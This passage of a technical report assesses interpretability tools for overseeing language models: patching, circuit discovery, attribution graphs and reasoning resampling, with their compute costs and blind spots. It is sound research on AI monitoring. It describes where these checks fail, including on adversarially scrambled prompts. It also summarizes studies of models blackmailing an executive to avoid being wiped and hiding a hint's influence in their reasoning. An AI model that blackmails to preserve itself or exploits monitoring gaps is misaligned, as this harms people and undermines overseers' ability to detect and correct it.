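Both methods do better at finding only the most important neurons. With 256 checks per layer, they found nearly all of the ten largest effects. But 256 checks in each of the model's 42 layers would take 10,752 runs, so R would be above 10,000 for one next-token prediction (calculated here).

Zhang and colleagues also tried learning each component's typical error from earlier prompts on the same task. For attention heads in two Qwen models, the learned corrections cut the error in average effects on factual completion by 75% to 79%, with no exact checks on the new prompts. On the name task in one of the models, however, the corrections raised the error by 52%. Where the corrections helped, they projected that the compute saved would match the compute used for setup after 500 to 2,700 prompts. This could help a developer who studies one behavior repeatedly, but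 an incident investigation usually involves a behavior with no earlier measurements to learn from.

### What the checks cannot catch

Exact checks remove false alarms and correct the size and sign of every effect on the shortlist, including a reversed sign like the one in π0.5. However, they can't recover a component that was left off the shortlist.

In Zhang and Wang's example from GPT-2 small's name circuit, one head ranks 7th by its exact effect, but attribution patching underestimates that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks the head 27th. It would be missing from a shortlist of 20 but included in one of 100. A longer list protects against moderate errors like this, but when saturation or cancellation makes an estimate tens of times too small, a component can rank below thousands of others.

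Kramár and colleagues propose a way to put an upper limit on how much a search may have missed. They apply their random-subset patching described above to the unchecked components, then use the results to calculate, at a chosen confidence level, the largest effect any of these components could have. Testing more random subsets tightens the limit, but it can still be wrong when components compensate for one another.

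Compensation also makes the exact checks unreliable, because each check changes one thing at a time. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found three connections in GPT-2 small that could do the name task with 86.7% accuracy with all the others switched off. Removing any one of the three from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to between 31% and 32%. A researcher who checked the three connections separately would measure each effect correctly but still conclude that none of them mattered.

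### Whether the circuits are consistent, specific and unique

A circuit is more useful for oversight if the same one appears whenever a model does the same task, it differs from circuits for other tasks, and no other circuit explains the behavior equally well. Studies in 2026 tested all three properties and found problems with each.

Li and Subramani extracted circuits from five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, the name task and science questions. They scored components with integrated gradients and, separately, with relevance patching, and kept the highest-scoring 10% for each of 1,000 examples per task. They defined a task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of its examples.

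When the components were whole heads and MLP blocks, the task's shared components made up 89% of a typical example's circuit with integrated gradients and 78% with relevance patching. But these circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. With integrated gradients, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits did. With relevance patching, the difference was 5.4 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks.

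With single neurons, the pattern reversed. Ablating a task's own neurons did 27 to 29 points more damage than ablating other tasks' neurons, but the shared neurons made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. A preliminary test with learned features in Gemma-2-2B gave similar results. An overseer could therefore get an explanation that is stable but applies to almost anything, or one that is specific but may not carry over to the next prompt.

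Better estimates would probably not fix the lack of specificity, because Li and Subramani measured the damage by ablating the circuits, and many tasks plausibly need the same large MLP blocks. The inconsistency of neuron circuits is harder to explain. The model may use different neurons on different examples, or estimation errors may change which neurons reach the top 10%. Telling these apart would require exact patching of hundreds of thousands of neurons on many examples, which Li and Subramani did not attempt.

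The approximation is a more likely cause of the disagreement between integrated gradients and relevance patching. On the same example, the two methods' scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Their circuits for the same task shared 23% of the components found in either circuit, while the integrated-gradients circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. Some of this disagreement may be real, because Li and Subramani's relevance patching measures the effect of restoring clean activations in an altered run, and backup components can make that differ from the effect of corrupting a clean run. But two accurate methods should agree more than this.

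To look for alternative circuits, Chen and colleagues trained a search to find a set of connections that does the name task with everything else set to zero, then ran it again with a penalty for reusing connections. Two of the resulting circuits in GPT-2 small had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96, and both did the task with 100% accuracy. Across 20 such searches, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit.

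These results come from running the reduced model, so exact patching would not eliminate the alternatives. However, a search over more than 32,000 connections might assemble a circuit that works in isolation but that the full model hardly relies on. Chen and colleagues argue that the alternatives are active when the model runs normally. Either way, an overseer who disables one circuit that explains a behavior may not stop the behavior.

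They also found that edge attribution patching selects different connections when only the names in the prompts change and the task stays the same. Estimation errors that vary with the prompt could explain this, but ACDC, which carries out real interventions, was also unstable. When they changed only the order in which ACDC tested the heads within each layer, 174 of the 608 connections it selected in at least one run appeared in every run. Replacing gradients with exact measurements would therefore remove one source of instability and leave others.

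### Working without an altered prompt

All the estimates so far depend on an altered prompt, which someone has to write. Seth and colleagues call this the practical bottleneck that has largely confined circuit discovery to a few standard tasks. Users of a deployed model don't supply a second prompt that differs from the first in one respect, so even a method with R = 3 can't simply run on every response.

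Some methods avoid the problem. Information flow routes use a single forward pass, without gradients, to trace how much each component adds to what later components read. Contextual decomposition, as Seth and colleagues describe it, splits each activation into a part that comes from a chosen component and a part that doesn't, and follows both parts forward through the model. Neither method intervenes on the model, so a developer would still need exact checks before calling the result a causal explanation.

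In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead compute gradients for many paraphrases of the same task, look for directions that the gradients share, and rank components by their share of those directions. On 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, this performed about as well as or better than the edge attribution methods. On the name task, its ten highest-ranked heads in GPT-2 small were all part of the known circuit. Each paraphrase needs a forward pass and a full backward pass, so 100 paraphrases give R of about 300 (calculated here). The ranking describes the task in general, so it is less useful for explaining a single response.

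## Attribution graphs

An attribution graph explains a model's prediction on a single prompt without needing an altered version of that prompt. It maps the features that were active and gives each connection a number for how strongly one feature drove another feature or the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) produced such graphs in *Circuit Tracing* for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small 18-layer research model. The method takes a lot of compute because a developer first has to train a second network, which can be many times the size of the model, and each graph then takes hundreds or thousands of backward passes.

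### From a prompt to a graph

The second network is a transcoder. Developers train it to produce the same outputs as the model's MLP blocks from the same inputs, using only a few features at a time. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, while many transcoder features respond to one that a person can name, such as Texas. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the model's activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
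2. Run the model on the prompt and build a replacement model for this prompt alone. Substitute the transcoder for the MLP blocks, add back whatever it got wrong as fixed corrections called error nodes, and hold each attention head's choice of tokens at its original values.
3. Compute the direct effect of every active feature on every later feature and on the output.
4. Prune the graph to the features and connections with the most influence on the output.
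5. Test what remains by intervening on those features in the original model.

With the corrections in place, the replacement model gives exactly the original output on this prompt. Holding attention fixed, along with the factors that rescale activations between layers, also makes the effects between features linear. For a source feature s with activation a and a later target feature t,

direct effect of s on t = a × w

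where w is the gradient of t's input with respect to a. Attribution patching uses gradients too, but its estimates go wrong where the score curves. Here nothing between s and t can curve, so the direct effect is exact however large it is. The error has moved elsewhere. The numbers are exact for the replacement model, and the original model may respond differently when someone changes a feature.

To decide what to prune, the software takes the absolute values of the direct effects and scales them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If A is the resulting table, the influence along paths of every length is

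B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose the output gets 60% of its input from feature X and 40% from feature Y, and Y also supplies half of X's input. Y's influence on the output is then 0.4 directly plus 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 through X, for a total of 0.7. The default settings keep the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the number of connections 500-fold. Because influence is calculated from absolute values, a feature that works against the answer can rank as high as one that supports it.

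Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) carried out the last step on Gemma 2 2B in *circuit-tracer*, a paper introducing an open-source library of the same name. They gave the model the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and found Texas features on the path from "Dallas" to "Austin". They multiplied the activations of those features by −4 and added California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, at 10 times their usual strength. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%.

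Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features to negative values, because setting them to zero did not change the model's prediction much. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

### Training the transcoder

Ameisen and colleagues estimated the training compute for two Gemma 2 models. The table compares their estimates with pretraining compute, calculated at 6 operations per parameter per token. Google's Gemma 2 report gives 2 trillion training tokens for the smaller model and 8 trillion for the larger.

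| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 2 million | 5 million |
| Transcoder training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Training operations | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 6.9 × 10²¹ |
| Hours on one H100 processor at 50% efficiency | 210 | 3,844 |
| Pretraining operations (calculated here) | 2.4 × 10²² | 4.3 × 10²³ |
| Transcoder training as a share of pretraining (calculated here) | 1.6% | 1.6% |
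| Transcoder parameters (calculated here) | 67 billion | 403 billion |

The true share is somewhat lower because Google trained both models on the outputs of a larger model, whose compute the 6-operation rule leaves out.

Most of the transcoder's parameters are in its decoder, the part that turns active features back into MLP outputs. A feature in the first of 26 layers needs a separate list of output weights for each of 26 MLP blocks, and a feature in the last layer needs only one. The average is 13.5, so decoder parameters per feature grow in proportion to depth. With L layers,

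parameters = features × width × (1 + (L + 1)/2)

where the 1 stands for the weights that read the activations. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and a width of 2,304, and Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers and a width of 3,584. The formula gives transcoders about 30 and 45 times the size of the models they explain. Multiplying these parameter counts by 6 and by the training tokens comes within 6% of the published estimates, so the decoder accounts for more than 90% of the training compute (all calculated here).

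A per-layer transcoder, in which each feature writes only to its own layer, would need about a seventh as many parameters as a cross-layer transcoder for the smaller model and an eleventh as many for the larger one (calculated here). But it needs more features to perform as well. Ameisen and colleagues found that, at equal training compute, cross-layer transcoders performed as well as per-layer ones or better, depending on the measure.

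Newer software wastes less of this compute. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released *CLT-Forge*, a library that splits the features across several processors and, once few enough features are active, skips the decoder weights of the inactive ones. It also compresses the stored activations used for training. In one run this reduced them from about 20 terabytes to 4, although the lower precision introduces an error of 12.5%.

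Using the library, they trained a transcoder with about a million features for Meta's Llama-3.2-1B on 300 million tokens. This took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 processor-hours. The formula above gives about 20 processor-hours at 50% efficiency (calculated here). The processors probably spent much of the time waiting for data, so a team using open software will probably need more hours than the table gives.

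A developer may not have to repeat this setup after every update. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that sparse autoencoders, a related kind of feature-finding network, often still work after a developer turns a base model into a chat model. It is less clear that a transcoder would still work after a larger change.

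It may also be possible to skip the training by tracing circuits through a model's own MLP neurons, though this would still require the backward passes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons gave circuits as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder features. A circuit of about 100 neurons was enough for a standard test of subject-verb agreement. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse than either kind of transcoder on all their measures, but they used only neurons above an activation threshold, so the two results may not conflict.

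### Backward passes per graph

One backward pass from a target feature gives the direct effects of all earlier features on it, so a full graph needs one pass per active feature. Ameisen and colleagues say that compute grows linearly with the number of active features and that the backward passes use most of it. Their largest transcoder for Haiku averaged 235 active features per token. A 100-token prompt would then have 23,500 active features, and explaining a single output token would take about 23,500 backward passes. Each pass takes about as much compute as a forward pass, so R is about 23,500 (calculated here).

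This is an upper estimate. Skipping the layers and tokens after each target cuts the computation to about a quarter on average, the same reduction as in exact patching. A backward pass can also skip the MLP blocks, which hold about two-thirds of the parameters in a standard design, because direct effects don't pass through them. Software that fully used both shortcuts would reduce R to about 2,000 (calculated here).

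Stopping early saves more on long texts. The software starts with the output, finds the features that influence it most, traces those back, updates the ranking and repeats until it reaches a limit. Zhao and colleagues used a limit of 4,096 features and up to 10 possible output tokens, for at most 4,106 backward passes. On the 100-token prompt, that is 83% fewer than the full count (calculated here). The table's figures, also calculated here, apply the same limit to longer texts and assume 235 active features per token and four bytes for each direct effect.

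| Length of text | Backward passes for a full graph | Memory for all direct effects | Share of features traced with a limit of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 23,500 | 2.2 gigabytes | 17% |
| 2,000 tokens | 470,000 | 880 gigabytes | 0.9% |
| 100,000 tokens | 23.5 million | 2.2 petabytes | 0.02% |

The limit keeps R near 4,100 at any length, but on a long transcript the software never examines most of the features. If the ranking misses an important feature early on, nothing that led to it will appear in the graph. Lower limits may be enough for simple prompts. In Ameisen and colleagues' example of a model completing an acronym, the 55 most influential nodes accounted for most of what the graph could explain.

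Setup compute matters less at these ratios. Training the transcoder for Gemma 2 9B takes as much compute as about 190 million requests of 2,000 tokens. With R near 4,100, producing the graphs for about 47,000 explanations takes more compute than that training (calculated here).

Even finding the active features takes more compute than running the model. The software has to evaluate all 2 million features of the Gemma 2 2B transcoder at every token. This takes about 9 billion operations per token, compared with 4 billion for the model's forward pass (calculated here). Recording features on every response would roughly triple the compute per request.

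Published run times are scarce. Hanna and colleagues tested their library on models of up to 14 billion parameters but reported only memory needs, not timings. Those needs ranged from 15 gigabytes for Gemma 2 2B to 40 gigabytes for larger models. *The Residual Stream*, the blog of Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the tool, puts the wait for a graph at "a few seconds". That is plausible for a short prompt. With 20 tokens and 100 active features per token, the backward passes for Gemma 2 2B take about 160 trillion operations, or a third of a second on an H100 at 50% efficiency.

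Longer texts take far more time. For the 8-billion-parameter model and 2,000-token request used in earlier examples, we estimate that a graph limited to 4,096 features would take about 4 minutes on one H100, and a full graph about 8 hours. These times are practical for investigating an incident afterward or analyzing a small sample of responses.

### How closely the graphs match the model

Ameisen and colleagues first tested the transcoder without corrections. When it replaced every MLP block in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of cases. The match would probably be higher on ordinary text, because the test excluded trivial tokens by using only those that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Individual reconstruction errors were fairly small, averaging about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku, but they accumulate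 from layer to layer.

Error nodes in the graph represent these mistakes. They have no inputs, so the explanation stops wherever one appears. Two scores measure how much this matters. Completeness is the share of nodes' immediate inputs that comes from features and tokens rather than error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt rather than at an error node. For one example graph from the 18-layer model, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. With per-layer transcoders, the scores for the same prompt were 0.78 and 0.37.

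The cross-layer transcoder probably has the higher replacement score mainly because its paths have fewer steps in which to lose influence. In another example, the average path had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. If each step keeps 80% of the influence, 2.3 steps keep 60%, and if each step keeps 78%, 3.7 steps keep 40% (calculated here). Both results are close to the measured scores. Shorter paths are only an advantage if the model really takes that few steps.

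Neither score measures whether changing a feature has the predicted effect. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measuring how much other features changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence in the graph. This matches the best result for attribution patching on factual completion, but the two are not directly comparable. The researchers held attention fixed in the original model too, which nearly guarantees that direct effects will match, so the test is more informative about whether effects continue correctly through several features.

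An attribution graph's causal claims usually get less accurate across more layers. When the researchers made the same change in the replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. Several layers later, the directions matched much less well, and the sizes of the effects could be badly wrong. Larger transcoders reconstructed the activations better but showed signs of doing slightly worse on this test, so a developer can't assume that using more compute for training will make the causal claims more accurate.

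### What the graphs leave out

Because the method holds attention fixed, it can't explain why a model attended to one token instead of another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku to choose which of three dates was the end of the Second World War. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature marked B as the correct option. It didn't show how the model had worked out that 1945 was correct, because that step happened through attention. In other cases, they found the graphs "essentially useless" for the same reason.

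Graphs can also be less complete for unusual prompts. In one test, a user used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for password-stealing software, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the cause of the refusal. Attackers have a reason to write prompts unlike the transcoder's training data, so graphs may be least complete in some of the cases overseers most want to understand.

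The graphs also show only active features. In Haiku, "can't answer" features are on by default, and recognizing a familiar name switches them off. When the model makes up an answer about someone it doesn't know, part of the explanation is that these features were inactive. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, so they again needed a second prompt.

Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out steps that the model takes. For an analogy that required naming Copenhagen's country, the graph from per-layer transcoders contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features in successive layers. The cross-layer graph reduced this chain to features in the first layer. The shorter version is easier to read and loses little if the model repeats the same information at each layer. But the chain also reinforced itself by exchanging signals with Denmark features, and the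 cross-layer graph hid this.

The training penalty encourages such shortcuts because it depends on the combined length of a feature's output weights for all layers. A feature that writes equally strongly to four layers has twice the combined length of a feature that writes to one, while four separate features that each write to one layer have four times the length in total (calculated here). Early features that write directly to much later layers can therefore reconstruct the outputs with a smaller penalty.

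An attribution graph can omit a step that the model depends on. This can happen even with a two-layer model small enough to understand completely. The model's first layer checks whether exactly one of a and b is true, and whether exactly one of c and d is. Its second layer checks whether both answers are yes. A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce every output using only first-layer features, each of which recognizes a combination of inputs. The resulting graph has one step, but the model takes two, and disabling the second makes it fail.

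Larger models show signs of the same thing. In Gemma 2 2B, cross-layer graphs show nearly all of the contribution to the output coming from the first two layers, while per-layer graphs spread it fairly evenly across layers. Nobody knows the model's true computation, so the per-layer graphs could be the misleading ones. But a graph that lacks a step for a particular fact doesn't settle whether the model considered that fact before acting. To test that, an overseer has to intervene on the layers in between.

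### Detecting reasoning errors from graphs

Zhao and colleagues tested whether software could use attribution graphs to check a model's work. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve problems step by step, built a graph at the end of each step and trained a classifier to predict from the graph whether the step was correct. The classifier used summary figures rather than the meaning of the features. These figures included the number of active features, the strength of their activations, how they were spread over the layers and how densely they were connected.

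The problems were Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and school math word problems from the GSM8K dataset. For the expressions, another model judged each step, and the researchers kept only the labels that also passed an automatic check. For GSM8K, they relied on the judge alone. They compared the classifier with methods that use only the model's output probabilities and with probes trained on its activations. The scores below give the chance, in percent, that a method ranks a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so random guessing would score 50.

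| Problems | Best method using output probabilities | Best probe | Graph classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 58.8 | 53.6 | 75.9 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 76.5 | 54.4 | 92.5 |
| GSM8K | 62.6 | 56.0 | 70.2 |

The graphs contain information that these less compute-intensive methods missed. However, the probes were a weak comparison because they scored barely above chance, and on two of the three tasks the best ones used the layer before the model had processed anything. Another natural comparison would be a classifier that uses only the active features and their strengths, with no backward passes. Removing the measures of how features were connected lowered the arithmetic score by only 1.6 points, so a version without the graph might keep much of the benefit.

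Even at its best score, the classifier would produce many false alarms in practice. To catch 95% of the arithmetic errors, it had to flag 37% of the correct steps. Only 1.2% of steps were wrong, so about 32 of every 33 flagged steps would be correct (calculated here). To catch 95% of the errors on GSM8K, it had to flag 80% of the correct steps, which is hardly better than checking everything.

The classifier also learned patterns specific to each task. Trained on arithmetic and tested on GSM8K, it scored 57.0, below the best method using output probabilities. Trained on GSM8K and tested on Boolean expressions, it scored 45.8, worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together nearly restored the original scores on arithmetic and GSM8K, but not on Boolean expressions. A developer would need labeled errors from each kind of work it wanted to monitor, and an agent's actions are much harder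 to label than sums.

Zhao and colleagues intervened in two cases. In one, the model was supposed to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), but after adding 5 and 9 it multiplied by 7 too early. The classifier flagged the step, and the graph contained a strongly active multiplication feature in the last layer. When the researchers set that feature to zero and reran the model from that point, it added 7 first and got the right answer, 147. In the other case, they corrected an error by strengthening a multiplication feature. These tests support a causal explanation of the two errors, but they don't show that the patterns the classifier relies on generally cause errors.

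The researchers call the method too computationally intensive to use as a practical verifier. A ten-step solution needs ten graphs. If each graph takes up to 4,106 backward passes and the steps are of equal length, R is about 23,000. Even then the search is only partial, because the transcoders had 128 active features in each of 32 layers, or 4,096 per token, so the limit on each graph equals the number of features active at a single token. Building a graph for all of the roughly 291,000 labeled steps would add up to 1.2 billion backward passes to the setup (all calculated here).

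### Reading the graphs

Other uses require someone to interpret the graph, and even a pruned graph can have hundreds of nodes. Researchers read examples of text that activate each feature, write a label for it and group related features. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) estimates that this takes a researcher one to two hours per graph, and tests whether a language model could do it instead.

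GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, wrote a description of each feature from five example texts. It then grouped the descriptions, starting with the 50 most influential features, and merged or removed some of the groups. Annotating a graph of 40 to 80 features took about 47,000 tokens and cost about $0.05. A graph of about 585 features took 942,000 tokens and cost about $0.60.

That is far cheaper than a researcher, but it can take more compute than building the graph. If the prompt has 20 tokens and the annotating model uses as much compute per token as the model under study, annotating the larger graph has an R of about 47,000, more than ten times the R of 4,106 backward passes. Storing the descriptions for reuse would reduce the compute, since the same features appear in many graphs. At $0.05 each, annotating one small graph for each of the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's scan would cost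 about $24 million, and each graph would explain only one token (all calculated here).

Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. A language model read a group's description and had to pick which of ten features belonged to that group. When the groups were of similar size, it succeeded 81% of the time with the automatic groups and 67% with the human ones. A second test, which used example texts instead of features, showed no difference between the automatic and human groups. Both tests measure whether a description fits its group, not whether the group explains the model's answer.

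A test on 100 questions like the one about Dallas came closer to that. Each question required an intermediate step, such as Texas, and the automatic annotator found it in 97 graphs. It missed the step in two others, and the last pruned graph didn't contain it. Suppressing the groups the annotator found generally made the right answer less likely, which supports their causal role. But the researchers knew in advance which step to look for. In an open-ended search, they annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences, had a stronger model choose the ten most interesting, and judged two of those worth reporting.

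The automatic labels were too coarse for arithmetic, where earlier work had already established much of the structure. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, some features compute the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum. The labels missed this distinction, partly because the annotator did not take into account where each feature was active or how the features were connected. People also mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues first labeled one feature as responding to any sum that ends in 5. They found that it was specific to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 only after checking its response to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100.

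## Resampling a model's written reasoning

An attribution graph explains a single token, but many models now write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. In rollout resampling, the model rewrites its reasoning from a chosen point onward. This method requires no access to activations and no trained transcoder, but explaining one answer can take thousands of times as much compute as producing it.

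A trace is the full written reasoning behind one answer. Like the transcript from Anthropic's security exercise, it can't show by itself what caused that answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a geometry problem, where two similar sentences in the trace propose checking for an error. The first did not change the model's probability of reaching its final answer. The second, which led the model to find a sign error, raised that probability from about 52% to 94%.

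Correlations across many reasoning traces don't establish which sentences caused a decision. Macar and colleagues had a model decide whether to interview job applicants. When the model wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", the decision was no 99% of the time. But the sentence had almost no effect on the decision, because the earlier text had already determined it.

### Counterfactual importance

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure a sentence's effect in five steps:

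1. Cut the trace just before the sentence.
2. Have the model write 100 rollouts from that point, each ending in a final answer.
3. Keep only the rollouts whose first new sentence differs in meaning from the original. A small language model scores the similarity of each pair of sentences, and the cutoff is the median score.
4. Have the model write 100 more rollouts from just after the original sentence.
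5. Compare the final answers from steps 3 and 4.

The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. With p(a) for the share of rollouts that give answer a without the sentence, and q(a) for the share with it,

counterfactual importance = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a)/q(a))

Suppose the model is right 40% of the time without the sentence and 70% of the time with it. If all wrong answers are grouped together, the sentence's importance is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.7) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3), or about 0.19 (calculated here). Du and colleagues object that this number doesn't show whether a sentence moved the model toward its answer or away from it, and that shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate it. Instead, they use the change in the probability of the original answer.

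One of Bogdan and colleagues' traces shows why step 3 matters. The model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Its early sentences pointed to 20, which is wrong, until one sentence proposed converting the number to decimal. That led to the right answer, 19. In one rollout, the replacement sentence also proposed converting to decimal and led to 19. Without step 3, this rollout would count as evidence that the original sentence made no difference.

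A sentence with high importance may still be on only one of several routes to the answer. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) found only 1 case in 178 where continuing from part of a trace worked better than starting again with the same total compute.

### What one trace costs

Bogdan and colleagues studied 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter model on ten hard math problems. The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. The rollouts from just after one sentence are also the rollouts from just before the next, so each sentence needs only one new set. A rollout from an average point in the trace is about half a trace long. With M sentences and K rollouts per sentence,

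R ≈ MK/2

For an average trace, R is about 7,200 rollouts, which total about 30 million tokens (calculated here). One H100 processor running at 50% efficiency would take about half an hour to generate them, though text generation is usually less efficient. The rollouts are independent, so a developer with enough processors could finish them all in roughly the time it takes to generate one trace.

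R grows with the length of the trace, because longer traces have more sentences. At the same sentence length, a trace of 100,000 tokens has about 3,400 sentences, which gives an R of about 170,000. Resampling from more points in the trace also raises R. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) resamples from every token and notes that the number of generated tokens then grows with the square of the trace's length. With 100 rollouts per token, R for the 4,208-token trace would be about 210,000. The sentence count and both R values are this report's calculations.

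### How many rollouts a sentence needs

The number of rollouts depends on the size of the effect. To detect a change from p to q four times out of five, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, a researcher needs about

K = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The table applies this to sentences that halve the rate of some outcome, such as a harmful action (all figures calculated here).

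| Rate of the outcome without and with the sentence | Rollouts per sentence | R for a 144-sentence trace |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 25% | 55 | 4,000 |
| 10% and 5% | 430 | 31,000 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 | 340,000 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 47,000 | 3.4 million |

The behaviors that most worry overseers may be rare, and 100 rollouts are far too few to study rare behaviors. Small effects are hard to detect even when the outcome is common. Du and colleagues calculate that 50 rollouts per cut can reliably detect only changes of at least about 28 percentage points, and that detecting a 10-point change takes about 392 rollouts per cut.

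Discarding rollouts with similar sentences makes this worse. If the model writes an equivalent sentence 90% of the time, only 10 of 100 rollouts remain for the comparison, and a difference of up to about 32 points could be due to chance (calculated here). Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become unreliable with fewer than ten. Du and colleagues avoid the filter by measuring how much a sentence changes the outcome relative to the model's average continuation, which includes rollouts that repeat the sentence. They prove that

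effect relative to the average = (1 − probability of writing the sentence) × effect relative to the alternatives

A sentence that changes the outcome by 50 points relative to its alternatives scores only 5 if the model would write it 90% of the time anyway.

Testing every sentence also produces false alarms. When Du and colleagues flagged steps one at a time using half of their rollouts, only 10% to 36% of the flags replicated in the other half. When they instead assumed that the probability stays level for a while and then jumps, they could pool all the rollouts on each side of a possible jump. A stretch of 25 steps with 50 rollouts each, for example, gave them 1,250 rollouts. Of the steps they selected this way, 97% to 99% replicated. But the method can attribute a gradual change to a single step, and they estimate that 2% to 13% of responses contain gradual changes.

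### Testing whether a stated motive matters

Macar and colleagues studied a blackmail scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. They collected 20 traces ending in blackmail from each of four models and generated 100 rollouts per sentence. If these traces were as long as the math traces, the experiment used about 2.4 billion tokens, and another model had to classify more than a million responses (calculated here).

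Measured by counterfactual importance, every kind of sentence at first seemed about equally important. This measure can mislead because a model may write a removed idea again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore added rounds of sampling. After each cut, they searched the new continuation for the sentence closest in meaning to the removed one. If the match was close enough, they cut again at that point and resampled, until the idea no longer reappeared. The number of rounds is the sentence's resilience. They then recalculated importance using only rollouts in which the idea never reappeared.

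Sentences about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If the outcome were an even choice between blackmail and something else, 0.003 would be a change of about 4 percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan had more effect. Inserting sentences about self-preservation also changed the blackmail rate very little.

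The values may also be this low because the outcome varied little between rollouts. If blackmail was already close to certain, no sentence could have made it much more likely. With even odds, random differences between two sets of 100 rollouts would alone give an average KL of about 0.01 (calculated here), so the outcome probably did vary little in many of these cases, unless the researchers pooled rollouts before comparing them.

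Measuring resilience adds less compute than the number of rounds suggests if the idea usually returns late. If the idea returns halfway through the remaining text each time, the extra rounds at most double R, to about 14,400. If it returns immediately four times, R is about 36,000. Both figures are this report's own calculations.

### Hand-written and resampled edits

Researchers can also insert a sentence and see what follows. This is a simple way to test, for example, whether an ethical doubt would have stopped the model. Macar and colleagues compared hand-written insertions with sentences the model produced at that point in the trace. To get the model's sentences, they sampled possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning.

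In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, hand-written sentences and sentences copied from other models or other traces had effects close to zero. Resampled sentences had larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behavior. A model seems more likely to ignore text that doesn't fit its own reasoning, so a null result from a hand-written edit is weak evidence that an idea doesn't matter.

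Resampled and hand-written sentences differed less in their effect on the text right around the insertion. In the blackmail scenario, 67% of resampled sentences and 65% of hand-written ones changed the model's immediate plan. On math problems, hand-written sentences changed the plan more often (65% versus 55%). Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context.

Finding a natural sentence adds little compute, since sampling 100 candidates of average length takes about 2,900 tokens, less than one full trace (calculated here). The rollouts that follow still use most of the compute.

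### Causes spread over many sentences

Sometimes no single sentence in the reasoning determines the answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favored a certain wrong answer. They selected 40 traces that followed the hint without mentioning it, put increasingly long parts of each into a prompt without the hint, and resampled the rest 100 times at each length. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they included more of the trace, usually without a sharp jump. The hint had influenced many small choices. For example, the word "Wait", which often comes before the model rechecks its reasoning, appeared 30% less often in traces with a hint.

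Sentence-by-sentence resampling is badly suited to influence that is spread across many sentences. If a change of 20 percentage points is spread evenly over 100 sentences, detecting each sentence's share takes about 980,000 rollouts per sentence. Detecting the total change by comparing the start of the trace with the end takes about 100 rollouts at each point (both figures calculated here). An investigator who expects this kind of influence therefore needs far fewer rollouts to test a few widely spaced points, but won't learn which sentences carried it.

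### Substitutes that take less compute

Researchers have tried several ways to avoid writing full rollouts. The table estimates R for the 144-sentence trace (calculated here, with the assumptions below).

| Method | R | Agreement with resampling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 full rollouts per sentence | 7,200 | |
| 100 forced answers per sentence | 35 | Favors different kinds of sentence |
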